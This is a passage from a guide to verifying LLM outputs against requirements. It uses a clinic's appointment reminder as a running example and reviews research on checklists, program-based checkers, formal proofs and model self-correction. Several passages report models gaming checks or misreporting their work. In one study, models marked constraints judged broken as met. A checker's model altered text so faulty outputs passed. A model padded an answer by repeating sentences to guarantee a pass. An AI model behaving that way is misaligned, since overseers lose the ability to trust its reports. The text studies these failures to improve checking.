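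Zhong and colleagues report how often answers passed at each level of coverage. Combining those rates with the share of items at each level, for local rules and content together, gives the approximate number of failures per 1,000 scored items:

| Coverage by the extracted list | Items | Pass rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 608 | 88.8% | 68 |
| Partial | 334 | 75.2% | 83 |
| None | 53 | 48.7% | 27 |
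| List contradicts the item | 5 | 25.4% | 4 |

The breakdown of the remaining failures leaves some doubt about the team's conclusion that applying the rules is now the main bottleneck. The team bases this on the 83% of those failures that concern items the list covered. But more than half of that group involve items that were only partially covered, where the list may have left out the detail that the answer got wrong. Only about 37% of all the remaining failures are clear cases of a model having the right rule and not following it.

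Still, a perfect list would not be enough. If GPT-5.1 met each item 88.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would fully pass only about 14% of tasks of average length. The real figure would be higher because failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. Strong coverage may also raise the pass rate less than the table suggests, because rules that are easy to extract are probably also easier to follow.

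Giving a model the rules from the start is a cleaner test of whether it applies them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each. Over several turns, a simulated user pressed for changes such as making the proposal more novel. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in a side conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate overall, but many of the proposals no longer met the constraints.

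The share of runs that broke or stretched a constraint despite restating it correctly depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the cases that Opus counted were stretches rather than outright violations. Human raters reviewed 109 runs and found an outright violation in 36.6% of those under pressure and 7.7% of those with a single turn, so the effect is real but smaller than the highest figures suggest.

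Reminding the models of the brief partway through helped only some of them. It lowered Qwen3-235B's rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but left Llama's almost unchanged, at 92.1%. The models' closing checklists included 229 constraints that the judge considered broken or stretched, and the models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none. A model that correctly recites the clinic's ten requirements has given little evidence that the reminder it wrote meets them, so the reviewer still has to compare each item with the text.

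### Errors in the list itself

A wrong value in the list can be worse than a missing one, because it makes the reviewer reject correct outputs and accept faulty ones. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) describes a constructed case in which a buyer needs a car for at least six passengers, for under $20,000. The model records both facts correctly but then writes "at least five" among its firm requirements. Even if every later step is sound, it could still recommend a car that is too small. In the clinic's case, a reviewer who copied the fasting time as 6 hours would pass draft C and reject every correct reminder.

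Hallak and colleagues' prototype program compares the numbers in the request with those in the list and flags differences of more than 10%. It catches the change from six to five (16.7%) but would accept a limit of 75 words instead of 80. The team warns that compliance must be judged against the user's exact requirement, and the clinic has no reason to tolerate any difference. We can't tell from this example how often such copying errors happen. Changes without numbers are harder to catch automatically, such as "SUV or minivan" becoming "SUV only" or a preference becoming a firm requirement.

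Lists seem to miss items very often when the requirements are implicit. Zhang and colleagues compared lists from five automatic methods with lists that experts had written from the instructions alone. The automatic lists recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the experts' items. This is far below the 94.4% on CL-Bench, partly because they used a stricter standard for a match, but it also suggests that models are better at extracting written rules than at inferring unwritten ones.

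The missing items made a large difference when models used the lists to choose the better of two answers. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 58.0% of the time with its own list and 85.3% with the experts' list. Using only two of the experts' items, it was right 75.4% of the time, while generating more lists of its own did not help. The gap is probably smaller in everyday work, because the test used deliberately difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looked more polished. Even so, a few minutes of an expert's time may help more than a long automatic list.

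*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in a list of requirements by having a model write a response designed to satisfy the list. A reviewer notes what the response still lacks, and the valid gaps become new requirements. The clinic could try to write a useless reminder that meets all ten of its requirements. A reminder that never says what the appointment is for would pass, so the clinic would have to decide whether it can name the test without revealing the diagnosis. The method's instructions exclude gaps that matter only to one way of answering, since these would add unnecessary requirements.

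Model-written lists already contain many such extras. In Zhang and colleagues' test, between 54.1% and 76.2% of the model-written items matched nothing in the experts' lists. Not all of these are mistakes, because the experts deliberately kept to essentials. When the team rated items by how necessary they were, 17.9% of the model-written items got the lowest score, compared with 10.1% of the experts'.

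Some extras, however, do serious harm. One user asked for Java code to convert "all the cases" of one database query language into another, which the experts considered unrealistic. Their list required the answer to state this and define a smaller scope. The model's list instead required a particular software library and programming pattern, which favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* classes such items as "misaligned or rigid" because they penalize good answers for omitting things that the request neither states nor implies.

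A strict remedy is to require a source for every item. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) requires each item to include a word-for-word quotation from the task and forbids changes to the list once the outputs are available. The quotations make invented items and copying errors easier to spot, and freezing the list stops it from drifting toward whatever the output contains. But rest breaks on the walking tour would have no quotation to support them. For the clinic, it seems better to allow inferred items but label them as such, so that a colleague can question them.

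A list can also become too long to apply. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in compliance for nearly all models once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Most models followed early items better than late ones, but Claude and Gemini models showed the reverse. Vasileva found almost no effect of position. Putting the most important items first is harmless, but it doesn't reliably make models follow them.

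Long lists also make checking less accurate. Boffa and You (2025), in *Large-Scale Constraint Generation*, asked a small model whether a sentence contained any word from a forbidden list. Its accuracy fell from 87% with 100 forbidden words to 62% with 1,000, where guessing would give about 50%. Much of the decline came from false alarms, in which the model reported forbidden words that weren't there. A filter that first picked out the forbidden words likely to be in the sentence raised accuracy at 1,000 words to 73%.

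With 100 words, however, the filter left accuracy about the same but cut the detection rate from 97% to 79%, because it sometimes discarded the word that mattered. Shortening a list is therefore worth the risk only when the full list is too long to check properly, so the clinic should check all ten of its requirements.

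## Checking requirements with a program

Ordinary code can check some items on the clinic's list without a person or model having to read the reminders. It costs almost nothing to run, and it counts the words in the thousandth reminder as accurately as in the first. But it works only for certain kinds of requirement, and mistakes in the code can produce thousands of wrong results before anybody notices.

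### What a program can decide

For the study of simultaneous constraints, Vasileva kept only constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden letter, that fixed rules could check using just the text and the constraint's settings. This excluded requirements to keep a formal tone throughout, make a novel argument in each paragraph, or be factually accurate.

Fixed rules can't decide accuracy in general, but they can check a single fact if somebody supplies the right value. The clinic's requirements fall into three groups:

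| | Typical requirements | In the clinic's reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A program can decide | Length, exact wording, format, counts, a schema (required fields and their types), whether code compiles, whether a formal proof is valid | At most 80 words; the date, time and phone number, given the right values |
| A program can decide in part | A required point in free wording, a banned topic | The medication list; no mention of the diagnosis |
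| Somebody has to judge | Tone, clarity, whether the text achieves its purpose | The request to cancel at least a day ahead, if any wording will do |

A search for "2026-12-14" catches draft B, which gives the date as "14 December 2026". A program can catch the 6-hour fast in draft C only if it has the correct figure from the preparation sheet. A check that only looks for "no food for" followed by a number of hours would accept draft C.

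Draft A, which omits the medication list, is harder to catch. Searching for the exact words "bring your medication list" catches it, but also rejects a reminder that asks the patient to "bring a list of your medication". Searching only for "medication" accepts that reminder, but also accepts one that says "keep taking your medication as usual" and never mentions the list. The clinic can avoid this problem by requiring the exact words. That won't work for the diagnosis, because a list of banned words that includes "diabetes" will still miss "your blood sugar check-up".

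Even a word limit needs a definition of "word". Vasileva's prompts define a word as anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" counts as one. If the clinic's program counts it as four, the program may reject a reminder that meets the limit under the prompt's definition.

Compilers, which translate source code into a form that a computer can run, also check only some requirements, so code that compiles may still do the wrong job. But they can catch errors in code that follows the language's grammar, such as a number used where the language expects text (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026, *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*).

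A partial check can be very useful if it targets the errors a model usually makes. Kim and colleagues collected faulty outputs from small models and had a larger model write simple filters for patterns in those outputs. In a test on summaries of workplace conversations, the filters caught 90.8% of the summaries in which Llama 3.1 8B leaked private data. One filter looked for phrases such as "approved by John". For Gemma 3 12B, the filters caught only 55.6%.

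Such filters may not work as well on another model. On functions written in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, filters caught 69.4% of the errors made by the model they were designed for, but 24.4% of other models' errors. If the clinic builds checks from a log of past mistakes, it should review those checks whenever it changes models.

### Turning requirements into a formula

Many lists mix items that code can decide with items that need judgment. NSVIF, a system that Su and colleagues released in January 2026, handles both kinds in five steps:

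1. **List.** A language model reads the instruction, summarizes each constraint in a sentence and writes a logical formula that shows how the constraints fit together.
2. **Sort.** The model labels each constraint as logical, such as a word count, or semantic, such as a positive tone.
3. **Check.** For each logical constraint, the model writes a short Python program that tests the output. If the program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it by default, and then judges the constraint itself. For each semantic constraint, a model answers a question about that constraint alone.
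4. **Combine.** Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, takes the individual results and works out whether the output satisfies the whole instruction.
5. **Explain.** If it does not, NSVIF names the violated constraint and shows the code or the model's reasoning behind the verdict.

Suppose the clinic uses one set of rules for all its appointments, only some of which require fasting. Part of its formula might be:

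W ∧ D ∧ M ∧ (F → E) ∧ ¬N

Here W means that the reminder has at most 80 words, D that the date is right, and M that the reminder includes a request for the medication list. F means that the appointment requires fasting, E that the reminder includes the 8-hour instruction, and N that it mentions the diagnosis. The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Draft A lacks the request for the medication list, so M is false, which makes the whole formula false, and the explanation names the medication list. If a model judges M, the request can use any wording.

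To test NSVIF, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, a set of 820 instructions with outputs. Each instruction asks for an English text that meets two to ten constraints. Of the outputs, 391 meet every constraint and 429 break at least one. With GPT-4.1, NSVIF reached an F1 score of 94.8%, compared with 69.1% for a plain model judge.

These scores make the plain judge look better than it was, because this F1 measures how well a checker identifies satisfactory outputs. A checker that accepted everything would score 64.6%. The numbers of wrong verdicts that Su and colleagues report make it possible to calculate detection and false alarm rates instead:

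| Checker, all using GPT-4.1 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 19.1% | 0.5% | 1.7 | 69.1% |
| Judge with an optimized step-by-step prompt | 90.4% | 44.2% | 1.5 | 67.1% |
| Debate among three roles played by the model | 72.7% | 15.3% | 1.6 | 78.9% |
| NSVIF without code for logical constraints | 81.1% | 12.5% | 2.0 | 84.0% |
| Full NSVIF | 94.6% | 4.6% | 3.3 | 94.8% |

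The plain judge missed four out of five faulty outputs. The optimized prompt and the debate caught far more, but they also raised many more false alarms and did not improve d′. They mainly made the judge more likely to flag any output. Most of the improvement in d′ came from using code to check the requirements that code can decide. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges should do better than 19.1%. The test also favors NSVIF, because eight of its ten constraint types are logical and the other two concern only tone and topic. NSVIF would probably help less with work that depends more on judgment.

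NSVIF also needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o-mini, its F1 fell to 37.3%, below the plain judge's 66.6%. The model put at least one constraint in the wrong group in 508 of the 820 instructions. It sometimes tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

Even with GPT-4.1, NSVIF accepted 23 faulty outputs. In each case, the model changed the text while passing it to the checking program, and the changed version satisfied the constraint. The clinic can avoid this error by having its program read each reminder directly from the file. NSVIF also rejected 18 correct outputs, 12 of them because of a wrong judgment on a semantic constraint.

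Telling a model which constraint it violated seems to make repairs easier. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 retry nine instructions it had failed to follow. It fixed all nine in fewer than five rounds when told which constraint it had broken, but three were still wrong after 15 rounds when it was told only that the output had failed.

### Checks that reject correct work

A check has to pass every acceptable output, including ones its writer didn't think of. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write such checks. For each of 222 tasks, an AI agent received the instructions and working environment, then wrote a program to judge other agents' solutions. The team ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included correct solutions in several forms, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

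GPT-6 Astra did best of the 19 models tested in a common setup. Its programs rejected 94.6% of the faulty solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the correct ones. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting faulty work than at accepting correct work. Across the models, the programs accepted an average of 79.2% of correct solutions when they only had to inspect function calls, 40.2% when they had to check changes to code, and 27.7% when they had to examine interactions or their results. More reasoning changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score by at most 1.3 points.

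The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a program that rejects everything also rejects every faulty solution. In detailed records for nine models, such programs caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrong rejections.

In one example, a customer wanted to remove three office items from an order but keep the hiking gear. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that identified office items from a list of words, including "keyboard", "chair" and "headset". The order contained a mechanical keyboard, an office chair and headphones. Because "headphones" wasn't on the list, the program counted two office items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

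When the agent submitted its checking program, it acknowledged that it had never seen a correct solution pass. Running such a program on one solution known to be correct should expose most programs that reject everything, though Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

One successful trial isn't enough, however, because whoever writes the check may make the same assumption in both the check and the trial. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a check for a DNA-analysis task in which one setting was optional and defaulted to "insertion". Its program treated a missing setting as blank and rejected four of nine correct solutions. The model's own examples of correct solutions all included the setting, so they passed.

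Model-written checks can also be too lenient. In a task that required changing a user's location, Claude Opus 4.8's program confirmed the new location but didn't adequately check that the name and email address stayed the same. The program accepted 12 of 18 faulty solutions.

Established benchmarks contain similar mistakes. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because their checks or answer keys were defective. In 35 of the 45, the checking program counted skipped tests as passes.

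The team looked for such defects by changing one part of each supplied check at a time and confirming that at least one verdict changed, a method called mutation testing. The clinic can do something similar with a small set of test reminders that includes drafts A, B and C, an empty message and several correct reminders in different permitted wordings. If switching off the date check changes no verdict, the set has no reminder that only the date check would reject, so the clinic can't use it to tell whether that check works.

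### When the program misreads the output

Before a program can apply a rule, it has to find the relevant text, and this step can fail even if the rule is right. In an audit of an early version of the constraint study, Vasileva found 5,733 disputed verdicts among 55,962 reported failures. About 65% of the disputed verdicts arose because a model followed the rule and then added a note that broke it. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" and add that it had avoided "j".

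Vasileva therefore had models put their final answers between markers, so that the program could ignore everything outside them. But some models quoted the instruction about the markers before giving their answer, and the program took the first marked text it found instead of the last. This error affected at least 7,581 scored rows across all the constraints. Vasileva corrected it and rescored the responses before the final analysis.

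The second audit found three other faults:

- The program treated tables, bullet lists and structured data as sentences. Among sampled near misses on rules about sentence order, 33% to 59% of the failures were false.
- On a logic puzzle, the program misread answers that contained more than one block of structured data, causing 1,051 false failures. Correcting this would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzle from 15% to 59%.
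- The program could not read some layouts of numbered lists. About 27% of the sampled failures on one ordering task were false.

Vasileva fixed the first two but not the third, so the published scores for that ordering task are probably too low.

To find these faults, Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked small samples of outputs that had narrowly failed, and Vasileva confirmed each disputed verdict by hand. The clinic could review its rejected reminders in the same way. This would miss faulty reminders that the program accepted, so the clinic would have to sample accepted reminders separately.

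The markers also affect the earlier comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini used the markers in only 47% of its responses. In the rest, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning. Vasileva attributes the small gap between Gemini's two pass rates to this, so Gemini's tendency to pass everything or fail badly may be due more to the scoring than to its answers.

### Valid form with the wrong content

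An output can pass a format check without containing anything useful. One of Vasileva's constraints required a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the responses that passed, the blocks were empty. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. The study describes the check as requiring non-empty blocks, but the program evidently didn't enforce this. Testing it on a single empty block would have revealed the fault.

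In another task, models had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forward and backward. Llama 3.1 405B ended by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order, which guaranteed a pass. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences, but two of the three pairs that had to match in length differed by one word, so it failed. Most readers would surely prefer Claude's text.

The clinic's checks have similar gaps. A reminder with the instruction "ignore the usual rule of no food for 8 hours before" contains the required words, and so does one with the correct date in the first line and a wrong date in the last. The clinic can fix the date check by requiring every date in the reminder to match the booking record. The fasting instruction needs a reader, because no list of phrases will cover every way of contradicting it.

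### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest program checks are in mathematics. In a language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from the previous ones by fixed rules, and a computer verifies every step. A wrong sign that a human reader might miss will make the proof fail if the argument depends on that sign.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presenting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of errors. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that some results were verified more thoroughly than others, and that OpenAI warned that some without a formal, computer-checkable proof might contain errors.

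It is unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had formal proofs. If they did, and the errors were in the reasoning, the formal proofs must have been incomplete or have proved something different from the written argument, because a proof checker would have rejected a faulty step. Three withdrawals are also weak evidence of how many errors remain in the other manuscripts, since one day is very little time to read more than 700 of them.

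Even a complete formal proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the one its author intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that a is never smaller than b, and writes this in Lean as "a − b is at least 0". For integers, the two statements are equivalent. But the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. If a and b are natural numbers, the formal statement is therefore always true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even when a is smaller than b.

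Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Any property can be proved to hold for every even prime number greater than 2, because no such numbers exist.

Someone who understands the problem therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. They also have to confirm that the proof contains no placeholders or added assumptions, which Lean can list automatically. This is usually much less work than checking the proof itself, which can be thousands of lines long.

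## Asking a model to check its own output

A program can't decide whether a reminder contradicts its own fasting instruction, so a person or a model has to read it. The cheapest option is to ask the model that wrote it. Early studies of such self-checks, from 2023 and 2024, found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse, though they could often fix an error once told where it was, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*.

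A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has that knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) introduces a test to distinguish these two causes.

### The same error in two places

Tsui puts the same error in one of two places. In the internal condition, the error is in the model's own answer, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the external condition, the same words are in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model stops without comment when the "3" is in its own answer, but corrects it when it comes from the user.

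The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a worked solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that models had really made. The size of the blind spot is:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's own answer) / P(correct final answer | error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the location makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own answer. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time in the external condition and 42.7% in the internal one, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

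Fourteen open models averaged 64.5%. None was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Among closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% over the three sets of problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On the hardest problems, the models reached the right answer 50.4% of the time with the added word and 20.0% without it, so the 7% is not the share of errors they left uncorrected. When the error was in the user's message, they reached the right answer 62.0% of the time.

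### What planted errors can show

This test measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked to check its answer, whereas the clinic would ask it to check. The internal condition also presents an answer that looks finished, so the obvious next step is to stop. In the external condition, the model has a new turn and may solve the problem again, perhaps without noticing the mistake. Tsui says the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation, and makes no claim about authorship itself.

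Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always revised its output after "Wait" would do very well. We therefore can't tell from the 89.3% figure whether "Wait" makes models better at spotting errors or just more likely to change what they wrote.

A planted error is often one that the model would never have made, so the model can probably produce the right answer. But many of the errors a model makes unaided come from gaps in its knowledge. When Tsui showed three small models their own mistakes as if a user had written them, they reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of its own mathematical errors, compared with 65.2% of planted errors in school problems, although its own errors came from a set that included much harder problems.

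Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as the minimum share of errors that these models had the knowledge to catch, but some of the new answers may have been right by luck. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary errors a fresh look would fix.

Planted errors may be a better guide to dropped instructions. A model that omits the medication list has the instruction in its prompt, so the omission isn't due to missing knowledge.

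### Why models leave their own errors alone

Tsui's main explanation is that training text rarely shows anyone correcting themselves mid-answer. In five datasets used to train ordinary assistants, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively.

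If this explanation is right, training on examples that contain corrections should shrink the blind spot, and reasoning models should have little of it. Both predictions held. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, and its average blind spot fell by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples weren't mathematical. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because on two of the three test sets the model also got worse at handling errors in the user's message, which lowers the blind spot too. But on the trivial questions, its success rate with internal errors rose from 13.6% to 61.9%, so most of the improvement was real. The reasoning models Tsui tested had small or negative blind spots.

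Another explanation is that a model writes a likely continuation of the text so far, which after a mistake is often text that agrees with it. If so, an interruption such as "Wait" should help, and it does. But this can't fully explain the blind spot, because the mistake comes before the model's next words whether or not it is in the model's own turn. The model must also respond differently to text in its own turn.

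Tsui tested this by measuring how the internal activity of two small models differed between the conditions. Tsui then subtracted that difference while the models processed an error in their own answer. The subtraction raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely changed the models' activity in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

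In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a mathematical account in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. Let hₜ be the model's internal state at step t. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small disturbance passes from one step to the next, and the product of these matrices, F, describes its effect over the whole text. F's spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If F is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu predict a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" will work if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

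Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ above 1.2 for two ordinary language models with blind spots over 60%, and below 0.85 for two reasoning models with blind spots under 10%. The training explanation predicts the same split, so this result doesn't favor the new account over it.

The threshold for "Wait" is a bigger problem. It is zero or negative when ρ ≥ 1, so any word should work in exactly the cases where the blind spot is supposed to occur. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is vacuous there, but its own calculation for "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot. The paper also gives an uncorrected average of 64.5% for its four language models, although its separate figures for them average about 36%. The training explanation has much better support.

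Two other studies suggest that the role of the text is only part of the explanation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of their own code. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct piece of code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. It was 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was much weaker for code that came from elsewhere, even when that code appeared in the model's own turn. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

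Models also let other people's errors pass. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), eight models often failed to correct false statements within routine tasks, even though they could correct the same statements in isolation. Failure rates ranged from 19.3% to 89.6%. A model working on a task may therefore leave an error uncorrected, whoever wrote it, which is a good reason to ask for checking in a separate request.

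### Training a model to judge its own answers

If the habit of checking comes from training, developers can train it directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* with three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model answered mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers against the correct ones. The model then judged whether its own answers were right and was rewarded for correct judgments. The team used equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that a model couldn't do well by always approving. For comparison, the team trained other copies only to solve the problems.

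The team then had the models judge solutions by a different model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at checking. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest improved at checking almost as much from training to solve as from training to judge. The advantage of training to judge could disappear in models hundreds of times larger.

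Models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The 7B model averaged 38.4% on six tests when trained to judge and 38.9% when trained to solve, with the judge-trained version using about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3%.

In the test closest to Tsui's, the team gave the 7B model 1,545 problems with partial solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes. The version trained to judge itself recovered far more often than the other two, which also supports the training explanation. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can supply the right verdicts. A developer would need reliable verdicts on omissions to train a model to notice a missing medication list.

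### Structuring the reasoning so that errors can be located

Detecting an error, locating it and correcting it are separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, presumably because a second attempt can succeed without the model detecting the error in the first. When the models had to locate the error first, the correction rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for the Claude model. Guessing the wrong location can evidently make a correction less likely than not guessing at all.

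Samanta and colleagues try to make errors in a model's reasoning easier to locate. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write its reasoning one complete step at a time. If the answer fails a check, the model identifies the first faulty step. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining steps.

The team tested eight models on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary reasoning. The models cut their reasoning at or before the first error in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for unstructured text. Three stronger models provided the reference verdict on where the first error was, but they often disagreed about the exact step. Restarting from an error-free beginning made success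 two to four times as likely.

The results were much worse when the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. The team tried a single check and three ways of combining nine checks. The d′ values here are calculated from the team's average rates, so they are approximate:

| The model revises if | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
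|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 68.3% | 33.1% | 0.9 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 69.1% | 1.1 | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine do | 70.2% | 30.1% | 1.1 | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 5.4% | 1.2 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Repeating the check mostly changed how readily the models flagged an answer, and did little for their ability to tell right from wrong.

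As a safeguard, the system went back to the original answer if the model marked the answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or if it ran out of attempts without approving a revision. Keeping the revision in those cases had spoiled 51% and 77% of the originally correct answers. With the safeguard, the method fixed more answers than it spoiled, and it beat two older self-correction methods on every model but the smallest.

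### Newer models and explicit constraints

Reasoning models often go back over their work before they answer, but this rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. In *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight such models, mostly less than 2% of these rechecks did so. A model can also reach the right final answer while leaving an error in its working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models. On school mathematics problems, 55% to 78% of the outputs had the right final answer with the planted error still in the working. Such an output is a near miss if the client also receives the working.

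Asking for a separate check works better on some tasks than on others. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer and then reconsider. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check clause by clause. Another used multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning problems. Stav and colleagues report spoiled answers as a share of all questions. The table gives them as a share of the answers that were correct at first, which is what matters to somebody with a good draft:

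| Model | Formulas: accuracy before and after | Correct answers spoiled | Reasoning questions: accuracy before and after | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 23% |
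| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 3.5% |

These results are encouraging because the clinic's requirements, like the clauses of a formula, can each be checked separately. However, a clause is either satisfied or not, while a model has to interpret a request to avoid mentioning the diagnosis. The strongest model spoiled the fewest answers to the reasoning questions, and newer models may well do better.

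Tests on written work are less encouraging. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. The questions could not already appear in published versions of a well-known psychological test. When a question broke a rule, the researchers told the model it had failed and had it explain why and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 new attempts that failed, 484 failed in the same way as before. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

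Some of those repeats would happen by chance if one type of failure was very common. Model judges determined what counted as a failure, and their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Still, the models were told which questions had failed, whereas a model checking its own output has to find that out.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested omissions more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then having the same model review them. The model found about half of the factual errors but only about a fifth of the important omissions. The prompt for reviews in new conversations asked whether anything important was missing but didn't list what should be there.

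### Setting up a self-check

Song's study also compared reviews in the same conversation with reviews in a new one. In the first version of the paper, the new conversation did better than every alternative, but most of that advantage disappeared when Song later excluded one set of results that could not be verified. The scores combine the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. After the exclusion, a new conversation scored 28.6% and a single review in the old one scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the old conversation scored 21.7%. The gap between that score and the new conversation's is statistically reliable, but the new conversations also used English while the old ones used Korean.

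Khullar and colleagues give a stronger reason to use a new conversation, because the models they tested rated the same code more accurately there. The clinic should do this, since it takes little effort. The new conversation should include the request, the source documents and the list of requirements, but not the discussion that produced the draft. In Song's test, the new conversation contained only the finished text, so the model could not tell whether the text left out something the user had asked for.

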